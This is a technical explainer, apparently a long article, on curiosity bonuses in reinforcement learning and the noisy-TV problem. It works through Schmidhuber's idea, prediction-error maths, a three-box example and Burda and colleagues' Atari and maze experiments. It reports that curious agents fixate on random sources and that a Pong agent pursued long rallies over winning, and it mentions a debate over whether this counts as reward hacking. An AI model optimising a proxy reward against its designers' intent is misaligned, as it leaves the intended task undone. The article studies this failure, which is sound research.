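# Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy-TV problem

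## What a curiosity bonus is and the terms it uses

A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that a reinforcement-learning agent computes for itself while it explores. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error on a numerical reward, and it works badly when the task rarely gives that reward. The bonus is meant to provide rewards in between. In its best-known form, which goes back to a 1991 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent uses a model to predict what it will observe next and earns a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The reasoning is that a wrong prediction points to a part of the world the agent hasn't learned yet.

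That reasoning fails when something can never be predicted. An agent watching random static on a television will predict the next frame as badly after a million frames as after ten, so it keeps receiving the bonus and tends to stay there instead of exploring. This thought experiment is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a maze. The name "noisy TV" now covers any source of observations that stays unpredictable to the agent however much it watches.

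### Agents, policies and sparse rewards

An agent, in this sense, is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At step t it receives an observation o_t, such as a frame of a video game or the joint angles of a robot. It picks an action a_t, and the environment returns the next observation and a number, the reward r_t. One such step, from an observation through an action to the next observation, is a transition. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions: a function that gives each available action a probability, depending on what the agent currently observes. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected value of

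r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Nothing else about the task enters the training. Whatever the designer had in mind has to show up in this sum or it has no influence on the policy.

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) explains that standard algorithms raise the sum of rewards by combining hill-climbing with random variation. They shift the policy towards behaviour that earned more reward, and they vary it at random to find out whether other behaviour would earn still more. If every attempt so far has earned exactly zero, hill-climbing has no direction to follow, and only random variation is left.

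Oudeyer gives the example of a robot with a ball beyond its reach. The robot can push a joystick that moves a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. An engineer wants the ball to move forward fast and sets the reward proportional to its speed. Several dozen continuous numbers define each arm movement, and most random choices of those numbers do not even bring the hand into contact with the joystick, so the ball stays still and the reward is zero. Random movements would take prohibitively long to produce the first non-zero reward, and until then the algorithm has nothing to improve on.

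Suppose an agent has four actions and only one sequence of twenty actions solves the task. A policy that picks at random succeeds about once in 4^20 attempts, or roughly once in a trillion. Real tasks are easier because many sequences lead to the goal, but they can still be too hard to solve this way. Burda and colleagues built a 3D maze of nine rooms in which the agent could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, in the room farthest from the start, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

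Engineers also write denser rewards, which is sometimes the right answer but hard to do well. Oudeyer describes an infant who wants a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. Rewarding the infant for getting closer to the sweets would give him feedback at every moment, but it would teach him to crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch out an arm. The solution involves walking off to fetch a chair, which would lower his reward. Oudeyer calls such a reward "deceptive". A child who forgets the sweets for a few months and plays with whatever is around him may learn to walk, climb and push chairs along the way. A curiosity bonus is supposed to produce this kind of behaviour in a machine.

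### The total reward

The usual way to add curiosity to an agent is to add it to the reward:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward comes from the task or environment, such as points in a game or the 1 at the end of the maze. The agent computes the intrinsic reward, or curiosity bonus, from its own models. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. The coefficient β sets how many units of extrinsic reward one unit of curiosity bonus is worth.

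Burda and colleagues, for instance, gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1 and the bonus a weight of 0.01 in five Atari games with sparse rewards. They tuned neither weight, and the bonus improved the score in four of the five games. With these weights, ignoring discounting, an agent that collects a bonus of 1 at every step needs 100 steps to match one point from the game.

Lowering β, the weight on the curiosity bonus, can steer an agent away from something useless only after the agent has found some extrinsic reward. Before that, r_extrinsic is zero in everything the agent has experienced, so its total reward is just the bonus multiplied by β. Halving β then halves every reward, which doesn't change which policy earns the most. People add curiosity for this situation, in which the bonus alone determines where the agent goes and a flaw in the bonus has its full effect at any positive β.

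Unlike most task rewards, the bonus also changes as the agent learns. The goal of the maze is worth 1 on every visit, but a transition that the agent once predicted badly may later be worth almost nothing because its model has improved. Burda and colleagues note that this makes training harder, since the rewards the policy learns from keep changing, but they accept some of this as unavoidable because a novelty bonus has to shrink as the novelty fades.

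### Forward models and prediction error

A forward model is a learned model, normally a neural network, that takes the current observation and action and predicts the next observation. With f for the model, the prediction error on a transition is the distance between the prediction and what came:

e = ‖ f(o_t, a_t) − o_{t+1} ‖²

At each step, a simple curious agent acts, compares its model's prediction with the new observation, and takes the error as its intrinsic reward. It then trains the model on that transition, so the same transition should produce a smaller error next time. The error can be measured in several ways. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats plain distance, squared distance and the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome as versions of a single reward, and the difference between them is minor for most purposes.

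Other choices matter much more. The model may predict raw pixels or some compressed set of features. The target may be the next observation, or something that has no connection with how the world changes. And the agent may be paid the error itself, the fall in the error since the last round of training, or the extent to which several models disagree with one another. Most of the dispute about curiosity bonuses is a dispute about these choices, because each of them changes what the agent does in front of a television. (Some bonuses use no prediction at all and reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited.)

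### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can go wrong because the agent has not learned enough or because the outcome was random. The first source of error is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would remove it. The second is called aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put the chances at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the second. Both kinds of uncertainty can also apply to the same object, such as the coin of unknown bias in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Watching more tosses reduces uncertainty about the probability of heads, but the outcome of the next toss remains uncertain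 even when that probability is known.

The noise floor of a transition is the prediction error that remains after all possible learning. It is zero when the transition has no randomness and high when the next frame is random static.

The randomness can reach the agent in two ways, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tests separately. State noise occurs whatever the agent does, like a television that is already on when the agent enters the room. Action noise is noise the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control.

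The line between ignorance and noise depends on what the model has access to. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's exact position and motion could predict better than chance. Similarly, an agent with a blurred camera or a small network may face a good deal of "noise" that a better-equipped agent would learn to predict.

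The phrase "more data" is also a problem because it doesn't specify where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. A hidden bit fixes the label at location 1, but all the training data come from location 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. A learner can collect data at location 0 forever without learning anything about the label at location 1, while one observation at location 1 removes all the uncertainty about it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the way data are acquired. This seems right, and it suits the study of exploration because an exploring agent chooses where its data come from. For such an agent, it is useful to call uncertainty "epistemic" if the agent could remove it by making observations available to it.

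One more quantity completes the vocabulary. Information gain is how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and the standard measure, which Hou and colleagues also use, is the divergence between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

information gain = KL( p(θ | data, new observation) ‖ p(θ | data) )

Here θ is a hypothesis about how the world works, and p is the probability the agent gives it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_after / p_before) weighted by p_after. It is zero when the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs. Rein Houthooft and colleagues used this quantity as the intrinsic reward in *VIME* (2016). An agent that already believes it is watching static gains almost no information from it, however large the prediction error. Many of the proposed remedies therefore try to approximate information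 gain with little computation.

### Three boxes

In a toy example that illustrates these terms, an agent can visit three boxes, and each box shows one binary digit per visit.

- Box A always shows 0, and the agent already knows this.
- Box B always shows 1, but the agent has never seen it before.
- Box C shows the result of a fair coin flip, fresh on every visit. The agent has never seen this one either.

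For box A the agent predicts 0 and is always right. For B and C it keeps a separate tally for each box and predicts the digit with a number p between 0 and 1:

p = (ones seen + 1) / (visits + 2)

Both counts refer to earlier visits to that box. The agent therefore predicts 1/2 on its first visit to a box, and 2/3 on its second visit if the first showed a 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the correct average for someone who initially considers every possible bias of the box equally likely. The prediction error is the squared difference between p and the digit.

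On its first visit to box B, the agent predicts 0.5 and sees a 1, so its error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. On its first visit to box C, it predicts 0.5 and sees either a 1 or a 0, so its error is again 0.25. An agent rewarded for its prediction error gets the same reward for both boxes, even though it can improve its predictions only for box B.

The two errors have different origins. If q is the true probability that a box shows a 1, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

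q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the noise floor, which depends only on the box. The second term is due to the agent's ignorance and shrinks to zero as p approaches q.

| Box | True q | First prediction p | First error | Noise floor | Due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent observes only the "First error" column. Calculating the last two columns requires q, which the agent has yet to learn. In box C, its opening guess happens to be the best possible prediction, but the agent can't yet determine that.

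A cleverer formula would not distinguish B from C after a single visit. If the agent starts out believing that all biases are equally likely, one digit yields an information gain of ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 in natural-log units, for both boxes. The boxes differ in how the error changes over repeated visits, so even an ideal agent would have to spend some time on C before it could justifiably leave. A reasonable bonus should be zero for A, positive for B until the agent has learned it, and zero for C after a modest number of flips.

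The box example is simpler than the problem a real agent faces. Each box has its own tally, so visits to C don't affect what the agent knows about B. A neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so learning about C can change what it predicts for B. The boxes also show single digits, while a real agent receives images with thousands of pixels. Hou and colleagues test the same basic contrast with pictures of handwritten digits, where one starting image always leads to itself and another leads to a random digit from 2 to 9.

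## Rewarding the error of a forward model

The simplest curiosity bonus is the prediction error itself, shown in the "First error" column of the box example. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the idea in his 1990 dissertation and proposed it again in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). He wanted to train better world models, his name for forward models. He explained in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that researchers often collected training data by random search, which wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well.

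Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the controller, the part of the system that picks the actions, whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. The controller then learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and improves, the reward for them falls, and the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber described this last stage as the controller getting "bored". In his first implementation, an extra output unit learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learned to choose actions that made this unit's output high.

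*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber's later account of the scheme, calls it adversarial because the controller maximises the same errors that the world model minimises. The scheme works only if the model keeps reducing the errors that the controller finds. Wherever the model can reduce its error to zero, the controller eventually has to go elsewhere for reward.

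Curiosity of this kind needs no special learning algorithm. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the original 1991 paper's point that the mechanism used for ordinary goal-directed learning also implements curiosity and boredom. Only the reward changes, so an engineer can add the bonus to whatever reinforcement-learning method is already in use.

### One step of the algorithm

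Modern versions add an encoder, a network φ that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called features. The forward model f predicts these features instead of raw observations.

1. The encoder turns the current observation o_t into features φ(o_t).
2. The policy picks an action a_t, and the forward model computes its prediction of the next features, f(φ(o_t), a_t).
3. The environment returns the next observation o_{t+1}, and the encoder turns it into φ(o_{t+1}).
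4. The agent computes the error e_t = ‖ f(φ(o_t), a_t) − φ(o_{t+1}) ‖².
5. It multiplies e_t by β and adds the result to the extrinsic reward, if there is any.
6. The forward model trains on the transition, which should make its error there smaller next time.
7. The reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely.

Suppose there are only two features. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the next observation has the features (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

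The agent has to compute the error before the model trains on the transition, because training first would shrink the error and so the reward. On the first visit to box B, the prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. If the agent added the digit to its tally before measuring the error, the prediction would be 2/3 and the error only 0.111.

In practice, steps 6 and 7 happen in batches. In most of their experiments, Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of a game in parallel for 128 steps each, then trained on the resulting batch of 16,384 transitions.

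### Surprisal and squared error

A model can also output a probability distribution over what comes next. Burda and colleagues define the bonus in these terms, as the surprisal of the next features:

r_t = −log p( φ(o_{t+1}) | o_t, a_t )

When the model assigns an outcome a probability of 1/2, that outcome has a surprisal of 0.69 in natural-log units. The surprisal is 4.6 at a probability of 1/100 and zero at a probability of 1.

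Squared error is a special case. Suppose the model's distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on its prediction f, with the same fixed variance σ² in each of d feature dimensions. Writing y for the features that actually came, the density is

p(y) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) × exp( −‖y − f‖² / 2σ² )

and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(y) = ‖y − f‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The second term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't favor one over another. The factor 1/2σ² only rescales the error, and β can absorb it. This leaves the squared error from step 4.

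The bonus behaves as intended in Box B. The box always shows 1, so after n visits the agent predicts a 1 with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and its squared error is 1/(n + 2)².

| Earlier visits n | Prediction p | Squared error | Surprisal −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |

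With squared error, box B gives less than half the reward of an unopened box after a single visit, so an agent that has other boxes to try will try them. The total reward from box B can never exceed π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, and about two-thirds of that comes from the first three visits. Surprisal falls more slowly, and its total grows without limit, but it takes a thousand visits to reach 6.9. Under either measure, the agent loses its reason to visit box B as it learns what the box contains.

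### A version for Atari games

A table of tallies is enough for three boxes, but a video game has too many possible screens for one. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, applied the idea to deep neural networks and tested it on 14 Atari games. They first tried predicting raw frames, but the resulting bonuses were nearly equal at most time steps and gave the agent no direction.

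They therefore added an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a small set of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They took features from one of its inner layers and trained a small two-layer network to predict the next features from the current features and the action. At first this forward model mostly predicted that nothing would change, so its error was similar almost everywhere. After about five epochs of 50,000 observations each, the errors began to distinguish new situations from familiar ones.

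Their reward at time t was

r = r_extrinsic + β × (e_t / e_max) / (t × C)

where e_max is the largest error so far and C is a constant. Dividing by e_max keeps the bonus on a scale from 0 to about 1. It has a side effect, since e_max never falls: one freak error early in training would shrink every later bonus. Dividing by t makes the bonus fade with time whether or not the model has learned anything. This limits how much a source of noise can pay, but it also reduces the reward for real discoveries that come late.

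Stadie and colleagues added the bonus to a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action is likely to bring. They compared it with the same algorithm using three other exploration strategies, averaging three trials per game. They report that the bonus did best in 7 of the 14 games by a measure of learning speed. That count seems to include *Montezuma's Revenge*, where every method scored zero.

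In *Bowling*, the agent without a bonus settled into knocking down six pins per frame. When the bonus was added, the forward model soon learned to predict that outcome, so the bonus for it fell and the agent tried releasing the ball from other points. Its best score rose from 68 to about 130. In *Frostbite*, new platforms appear as the player advances, so the bonus rewarded progress. The score rose from 369 to 649 with an autoencoder trained beforehand, but only to 380 with one retrained during play.

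In *Q\*bert* the bonus lowered the score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background changes colour after the first level, and the forward model could not adapt quickly enough, so almost every state looked new and received nearly the same bonus. The colour change was regular and involved no randomness, but it was large enough in feature space to hide the differences that could have guided the agent.

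Stadie and colleagues also noted that the whole approach is limited because the bonus treats every wrong prediction as a sign of an inaccurate model, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic.

### What the features have to do

The *Q\*bert* result depends on what the model predicts, and Burda and colleagues tried to work out what makes a good target. They list three criteria:

- Features should be compact, with few dimensions and without irrelevant parts of the observation.
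- They should be sufficient, containing everything important, because the agent earns no bonus for a discovery that the features leave out.
- They should be stable, so that the same observation gets the same features throughout training.

Raw pixels are sufficient and stable, but they aren't compact. The study used greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers each. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the model predicts a four-pixel ball in entirely the wrong place, it is wrong about four pixels where it predicted the ball and four where the ball is, for a squared error of about 8. An additional error of 0.05 on every background pixel would add nearly 18, so the agent would get more reward from small errors in the background than from misplacing the ball.

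An encoder can't simply learn whatever features are easiest to predict. If it gave every screen the same features, they would be compact and perfectly stable, but the forward model would predict them without error and the agent would never receive a bonus.

Stability matters because the bonus already changes as the forward model improves. If the encoder is still learning, the prediction targets change too, and a transition the model had learned to predict can produce a high bonus again even though nothing in the game is new.

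Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features against these criteria:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

Random features come from a network whose random weights are never trained, so the features stay fixed, but whether they preserve important details depends on chance. A variational autoencoder represents each image as a probability distribution over features. It keeps most of the information in the image, including irrelevant details. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next, and they may omit things that the agent can't immediately affect.

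No option meets all three criteria, so choosing between them takes experiments. Pixels did badly in every environment where the study compared the four. The variational autoencoder did reasonably well but was somewhat unstable. Random features did surprisingly well, losing to inverse-dynamics features in only 55% of the Atari games. One likely reason is that a fixed target is easier to learn. Another is that Atari screens are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters, in which case the result may not extend to richer images.

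A small experiment in *Super Mario Bros.* supports the same conclusion. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in the first level, then moved them to others. Agents with either kind of features benefited from this training in a second level with the same daytime colours, but only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited in a level set at night. Burda and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, since it covers two pairs of levels in one game.

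### Scale and the end of an episode

The size of a curiosity bonus depends on the encoder and the game, and it shrinks as the model learns, which makes it hard for the agent to estimate future reward. Burda and colleagues divided each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of bonuses. At any given moment, a transition with twice the error still gets twice the bonus. They also had a random agent play 10,000 steps of each game to find the typical range of its observations, which they used to rescale the inputs.

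They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, which affects how to read their results. Reinforcement-learning environments normally send this signal when, for example, the player dies, and the algorithm counts no reward beyond that point. If the bonus is never negative, every extra step can only add to the total, so the agent has a reason to stay alive that has nothing to do with curiosity. In some games, survival is nearly the whole task. They point out that an agent in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, would score highly if it earned just +1 for every step alive.

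So they removed the signal. The sum of rewards now continues through death, which becomes an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. In practice, the agents still learned to avoid dying. They had seen the opening many times and could predict it well, so returning to it gave them little reward.

### Playing without a score

Burda and colleagues ran curious agents without extrinsic reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robotics tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes, one of which contained the television. Most of the curves they report are averages of three runs from different random starting points, or seeds. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

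Agents with inverse-dynamics features earned more game reward than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The paper's appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, but these agents had no information about what earned points. In *Breakout*, the score rose because each broken brick made the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict.

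In the other environments, a Mario agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot (the "Ant") developed something like a walk, and an agent in a juggling task learned to intercept and strike two balls. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours at random.

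In other games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. The paper suggests that the score may have little to do with exploration in such games, or that the agent may have explored inefficiently.

### Why curiosity earned points

Burda and colleagues suggest that the successes reflect how people design games. Designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so seeking novelty often earns points.

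This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. A direct test would change only how a game awards points or where it places new things. Changing the points needs no new experiment, because the agent never sees the score and would play the same way under any scoring rule. If every game awarded its points with the opposite sign, the same agents would score worse than random play in the 75% of games where they now score better. The percentages therefore reflect how well novelty matches points in these particular games, and are little evidence of how well curious agents would score elsewhere.

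The earlier results from Stadie and colleagues support the explanation in part. *Frostbite* fits it well, because its new platforms reward progress with novelty. *Q\*bert* also greets a player who finishes the first level with something new, yet the bonus lowered the score there. A designer's novelty seems to help only when the model can learn it quickly enough to tell one new thing from another. (Those agents also received the game score, so the comparison isn't exact.)

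Survival could explain many of the same successes. Dying sends the agent back to a part of the game it can already predict, so a curious agent tends to stay alive, and in many games staying alive earns points. This explanation requires only a familiar starting position, not a carefully planned series of challenges. *Breakout* fits both explanations, since the agent avoids the reset and also seeks out more complicated patterns of bricks.

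Ordinary *Pong*, against the built-in opponent, is easier to interpret. The curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, and the authors conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces. *Pong* awards points for winning a rally, but a curious agent gains more from keeping the ball in play, so the bonus produced competent play directed at the wrong goal. The study doesn't show how many of its successes came from survival and how many from novelty that happened to lie where the agent needed to go to score. I expect the proportions vary a good deal from game to game.

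Researchers now often use plain prediction error as a baseline for newer bonuses. For example, Bhaskara and Wang compared their 2026 method with it on training a world model, the purpose for which Schmidhuber first proposed prediction error.

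## Why agents fixate on unpredictable sources

A controller gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's sense, only if the model can reduce the errors that earn the reward. Errors caused by randomness never go away, so the controller keeps earning reward for them. Burda and colleagues make this point with a short argument about entropy, the average surprisal of an outcome under its true probabilities.

### The entropy argument

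Let p be the true distribution of what comes next on some transition, and m the distribution that the model predicts. The agent's expected bonus, averaged over what really happens, is

E[−log m(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ m)

where H(p) is the entropy and the KL term measures how far the model is from the truth. Training shrinks the KL term but has no effect on the entropy. With a perfect model, the expected bonus equals the entropy, and the policy that earns the most is the one that seeks out the most random transitions.

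The fixation gets worse as the model learns. Early in training, the KL term is large almost everywhere, so the agent can get a bonus in many other places. Once the model has learned the rest of the world, only the noise still produces a bonus. The optimisation is working correctly throughout, which is one reason people dispute whether to call the result reward hacking.

The argument needs a small correction for most implementations, because they use squared error. The best possible prediction is then the average of the next features, and the error that remains is their variance. Variance and entropy can rank sources very differently. Suppose there are two screens of 7,056 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the first, each pixel independently takes the value 0.50 or 0.51 at random, so the screen's entropy is about 4,891 in natural-log units but its total variance is about 0.18.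 The second flips at random between all black and all white, so its entropy is 0.69 but its variance is 1,764. An agent rewarded for exact surprisal would prefer the faint flicker, while an agent rewarded for squared error would prefer the flashing screen, and neither agent's reward would fade with training.

Noise also has to vary between transitions to attract an agent. A television attracts the agent because it's much noisier than the corridor outside. If every transition were equally noisy, the noise would add the same constant to every expected bonus. In a task without episode endings, that constant wouldn't favour one policy over another, though the noise would make useful differences in the bonus harder to detect.

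### Counting the bonus from a coin

In the box example, the agent predicts box C with p = (ones seen + 1)/(n + 2) after n visits. For a fair coin, the number of ones averages n/2 and has a variance of n/4. The prediction therefore averages exactly 1/2, with a variance of n/(4(n + 2)²). Adding the noise floor of 1/4 gives

expected error on visit n + 1 = 1/4 + n / (4(n + 2)²)

| Earlier visits n | Error, box B | Expected error, box C | Total including this visit, B | Total including this visit, C |
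|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.361 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.281 | 0.424 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.464 | 1.089 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.550 | 2.457 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.252 | 0.635 | 25.98 |

The error on the coin rises at first, because the opening guess of 1/2 happens to be right and a few flips pull the agent away from it. It then falls back towards 0.25 but never goes below. Everything that box B can ever yield adds up to about 0.645, and three visits to the coin already yield about 0.81 on average. Strictly, an agent maximising its error over a long run shouldn't visit box B even once, since the first visit earns 0.25 and any extra coin flip earns slightly more. (A real agent has to find this out by trial, so it would look inside B a few times first.)

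Surprisal gives the same picture. Ten coin flips yield at least 6.93 on average, about as much as a thousand visits to box B.

The agent keeps earning the bonus even after 100 flips have given it good evidence that the coin is roughly fair. Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* avoids this by defining surprise as a change in the observer's beliefs, the quantity called information gain above. In the paper's example, a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps exciting simple visual detectors but soon stops being surprising under this definition. For the coin, flip 101 still has a surprisal of about 0.69, but its expected information gain is only about 0.005.

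Schmidhuber (2010) uses a similar example, with learnable patterns in red boxes and white noise in blue ones. An agent rewarded for improving its model only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, whereas one rewarded for prediction error could stay at a single blue box indefinitely.

### How the noise became a television

Schmidhuber recognised the problem almost as soon as he had proposed the bonus. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he warned that in a non-deterministic environment the controller will focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and keep receiving reward there, even though nobody can expect the world model to improve. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he attributed the mistake to his first design's optimistic assumption that the model will improve wherever its error is high.

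Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of "a screen full of white noise", whereas the 1991 paper has no television. The 2007 paper also describes an agent that always stays in the dark, where its observations are perfectly predictable. Both agents' observations are equally uninteresting, so a good curiosity bonus should reward neither agent.

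It is unclear who first turned the screen into a television. In 2018 Burda and colleagues already called the noisy-TV problem a common thought experiment, and one of them, Harri Edwards, said the same in Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*. Later papers, such as *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), often cite Schmidhuber's 1991 work for the problem, which is fair for the argument but not for the television image.

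### Screens, remote controls and hidden patterns

State noise, such as a screen that is always on, gives the agent a bonus only while the agent looks at it, so the agent has to stay nearby to keep earning the bonus. Action noise is triggered by the agent itself, for example with a remote control that works anywhere, so the agent can earn the bonus wherever it stands.

Hou and colleagues built both state noise and action noise into a 3D maze with three rooms. For state noise, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. For action noise, the agent saw a random photograph instead of its normal view whenever it chose to stay idle.

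They also tested action noise in *MountainCar*, a task in which a car drives back and forth in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control, and whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed. They measured exploration over five runs by dividing the possible states into 100 bins and counting how many the agent visited. An agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features visited 90.92% of the bins without the extra control and 12.80% with it.

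The test itself causes some of that drop, because the car can't move while the noise is on. A policy that set the noise control at random would put it above zero half the time and lose half its driving time. But with six other bonuses in the same test, coverage fell by between 12% and 64%, compared with 86% here, so most of the drop seems to come from the bonus.

An unpredictable source doesn't have to be random. Suppose a lamp repeats the pattern off, off, on, on. For an agent that sees only the lamp's current state, "off" leads to "off" half the time and to "on" the other half. Its best prediction is 1/2, and its squared error stays at 0.25, as with the coin. An agent that also remembers the previous state can predict the lamp perfectly. Burda and colleagues gave their forward model the last four frames of the game for a similar reason.

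They list three ways in which a world that isn't truly random can cause the same failure:

- The agent may see only part of the state, as with the lamp.
- The model may be too limited to represent the rule. A screen driven by a good pseudorandom number generator follows an exact rule, but an ordinary forward model has no realistic chance of learning it.
- The learning algorithm may fail to find a rule that the model could represent.

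Schmidhuber raised a milder version of this problem in 1991. He wanted the agent to learn the easy parts of an environment before the parts that are difficult but learnable, and rewarding prediction error gives it no reason to do so. In 2006 he added that high prediction error doesn't guarantee that the predictor will improve, even in a deterministic world, because the predictor and its learning algorithm have limits.

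Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard formula to separate these causes:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the prediction error that no model could remove using the same inputs. Bias is how far the model's predictions are off when averaged over the training sets it might have received, and variance is how much those predictions change from one training set to another. The agent observes only the total error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that a curious agent should look for high variance, because high noise or bias can make the total large when there's little to learn.

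The formula is useful, but the advice doesn't always work. Box B always shows a 1, so the agent's prediction after n visits is the same every time and has no variance. All of its error is bias left over from the opening guess of 1/2, which more visits remove. The agent's prediction for the coin has no bias, so the learnable part of its error is all variance. An agent looking for variance would choose the coin over box B, at least for a while. Bias is a trap only when training can't remove it, as when the model is too small.

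### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues hadn't seen the problem in their games, so they built an environment to show it. They added a television to their earlier nine-room maze, made with the Unity game engine, where only the goal gives an extrinsic reward. They also gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared an agent that predicted inverse-dynamics features with one that predicted random features, each with and without the television. Both agents received a reward for reaching the goal as well as the curiosity bonus. Because the maze was slow to run, the experiment used 32 parallel copies instead of the usual 128. It also collected 512 steps from each copy between updates, instead of 128, so that the agents could learn quickly from the rare reward.

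Both agents learned far more slowly with the television than without it, but in very long runs they sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

People often describe this result more strongly than the paper does. Google's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows an agent getting stuck when it meets the television and calls this "procrastination-like behaviour". Bhaskara and Wang, in a 2026 blog post, credit Burda and colleagues with showing that an agent in front of white noise "will stare at it forever". The entropy argument predicts this for an ideal agent that maximises only the bonus. But the agents in the maze also had a goal to find, the television changed channels instead of showing static, and some agents eventually got away.

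The paper reports how well the agents reached the goal in the maze, but not how long they spent watching the television. An agent could have learned slowly because it was stuck at the television, or because the television made its rewards more erratic and its training less efficient. Mavor-Parker and colleagues provide more direct evidence from MiniGrid, a simple grid world with rooms and doors, where they counted how many different states each agent visited. Without a television, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored more than one with no bonus. With a television that responded to its actions, the prediction-error agent hardly explored in the four-room or six-room layout. This supports the usual explanation that the agent stops looking around.

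### What lets an agent leave

An agent with a goal has to weigh the goal against the television. Suppose it has already learned the maze and found the goal, which takes L steps to reach and gives a reward of 1, after which the agent starts again. Suppose also that watching the television earns b more curiosity bonus per step than walking does. Ignoring discounting, walking to the goal over and over earns 1/L per step in extrinsic reward. The agent does better by leaving the television if

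β × b < 1 / L

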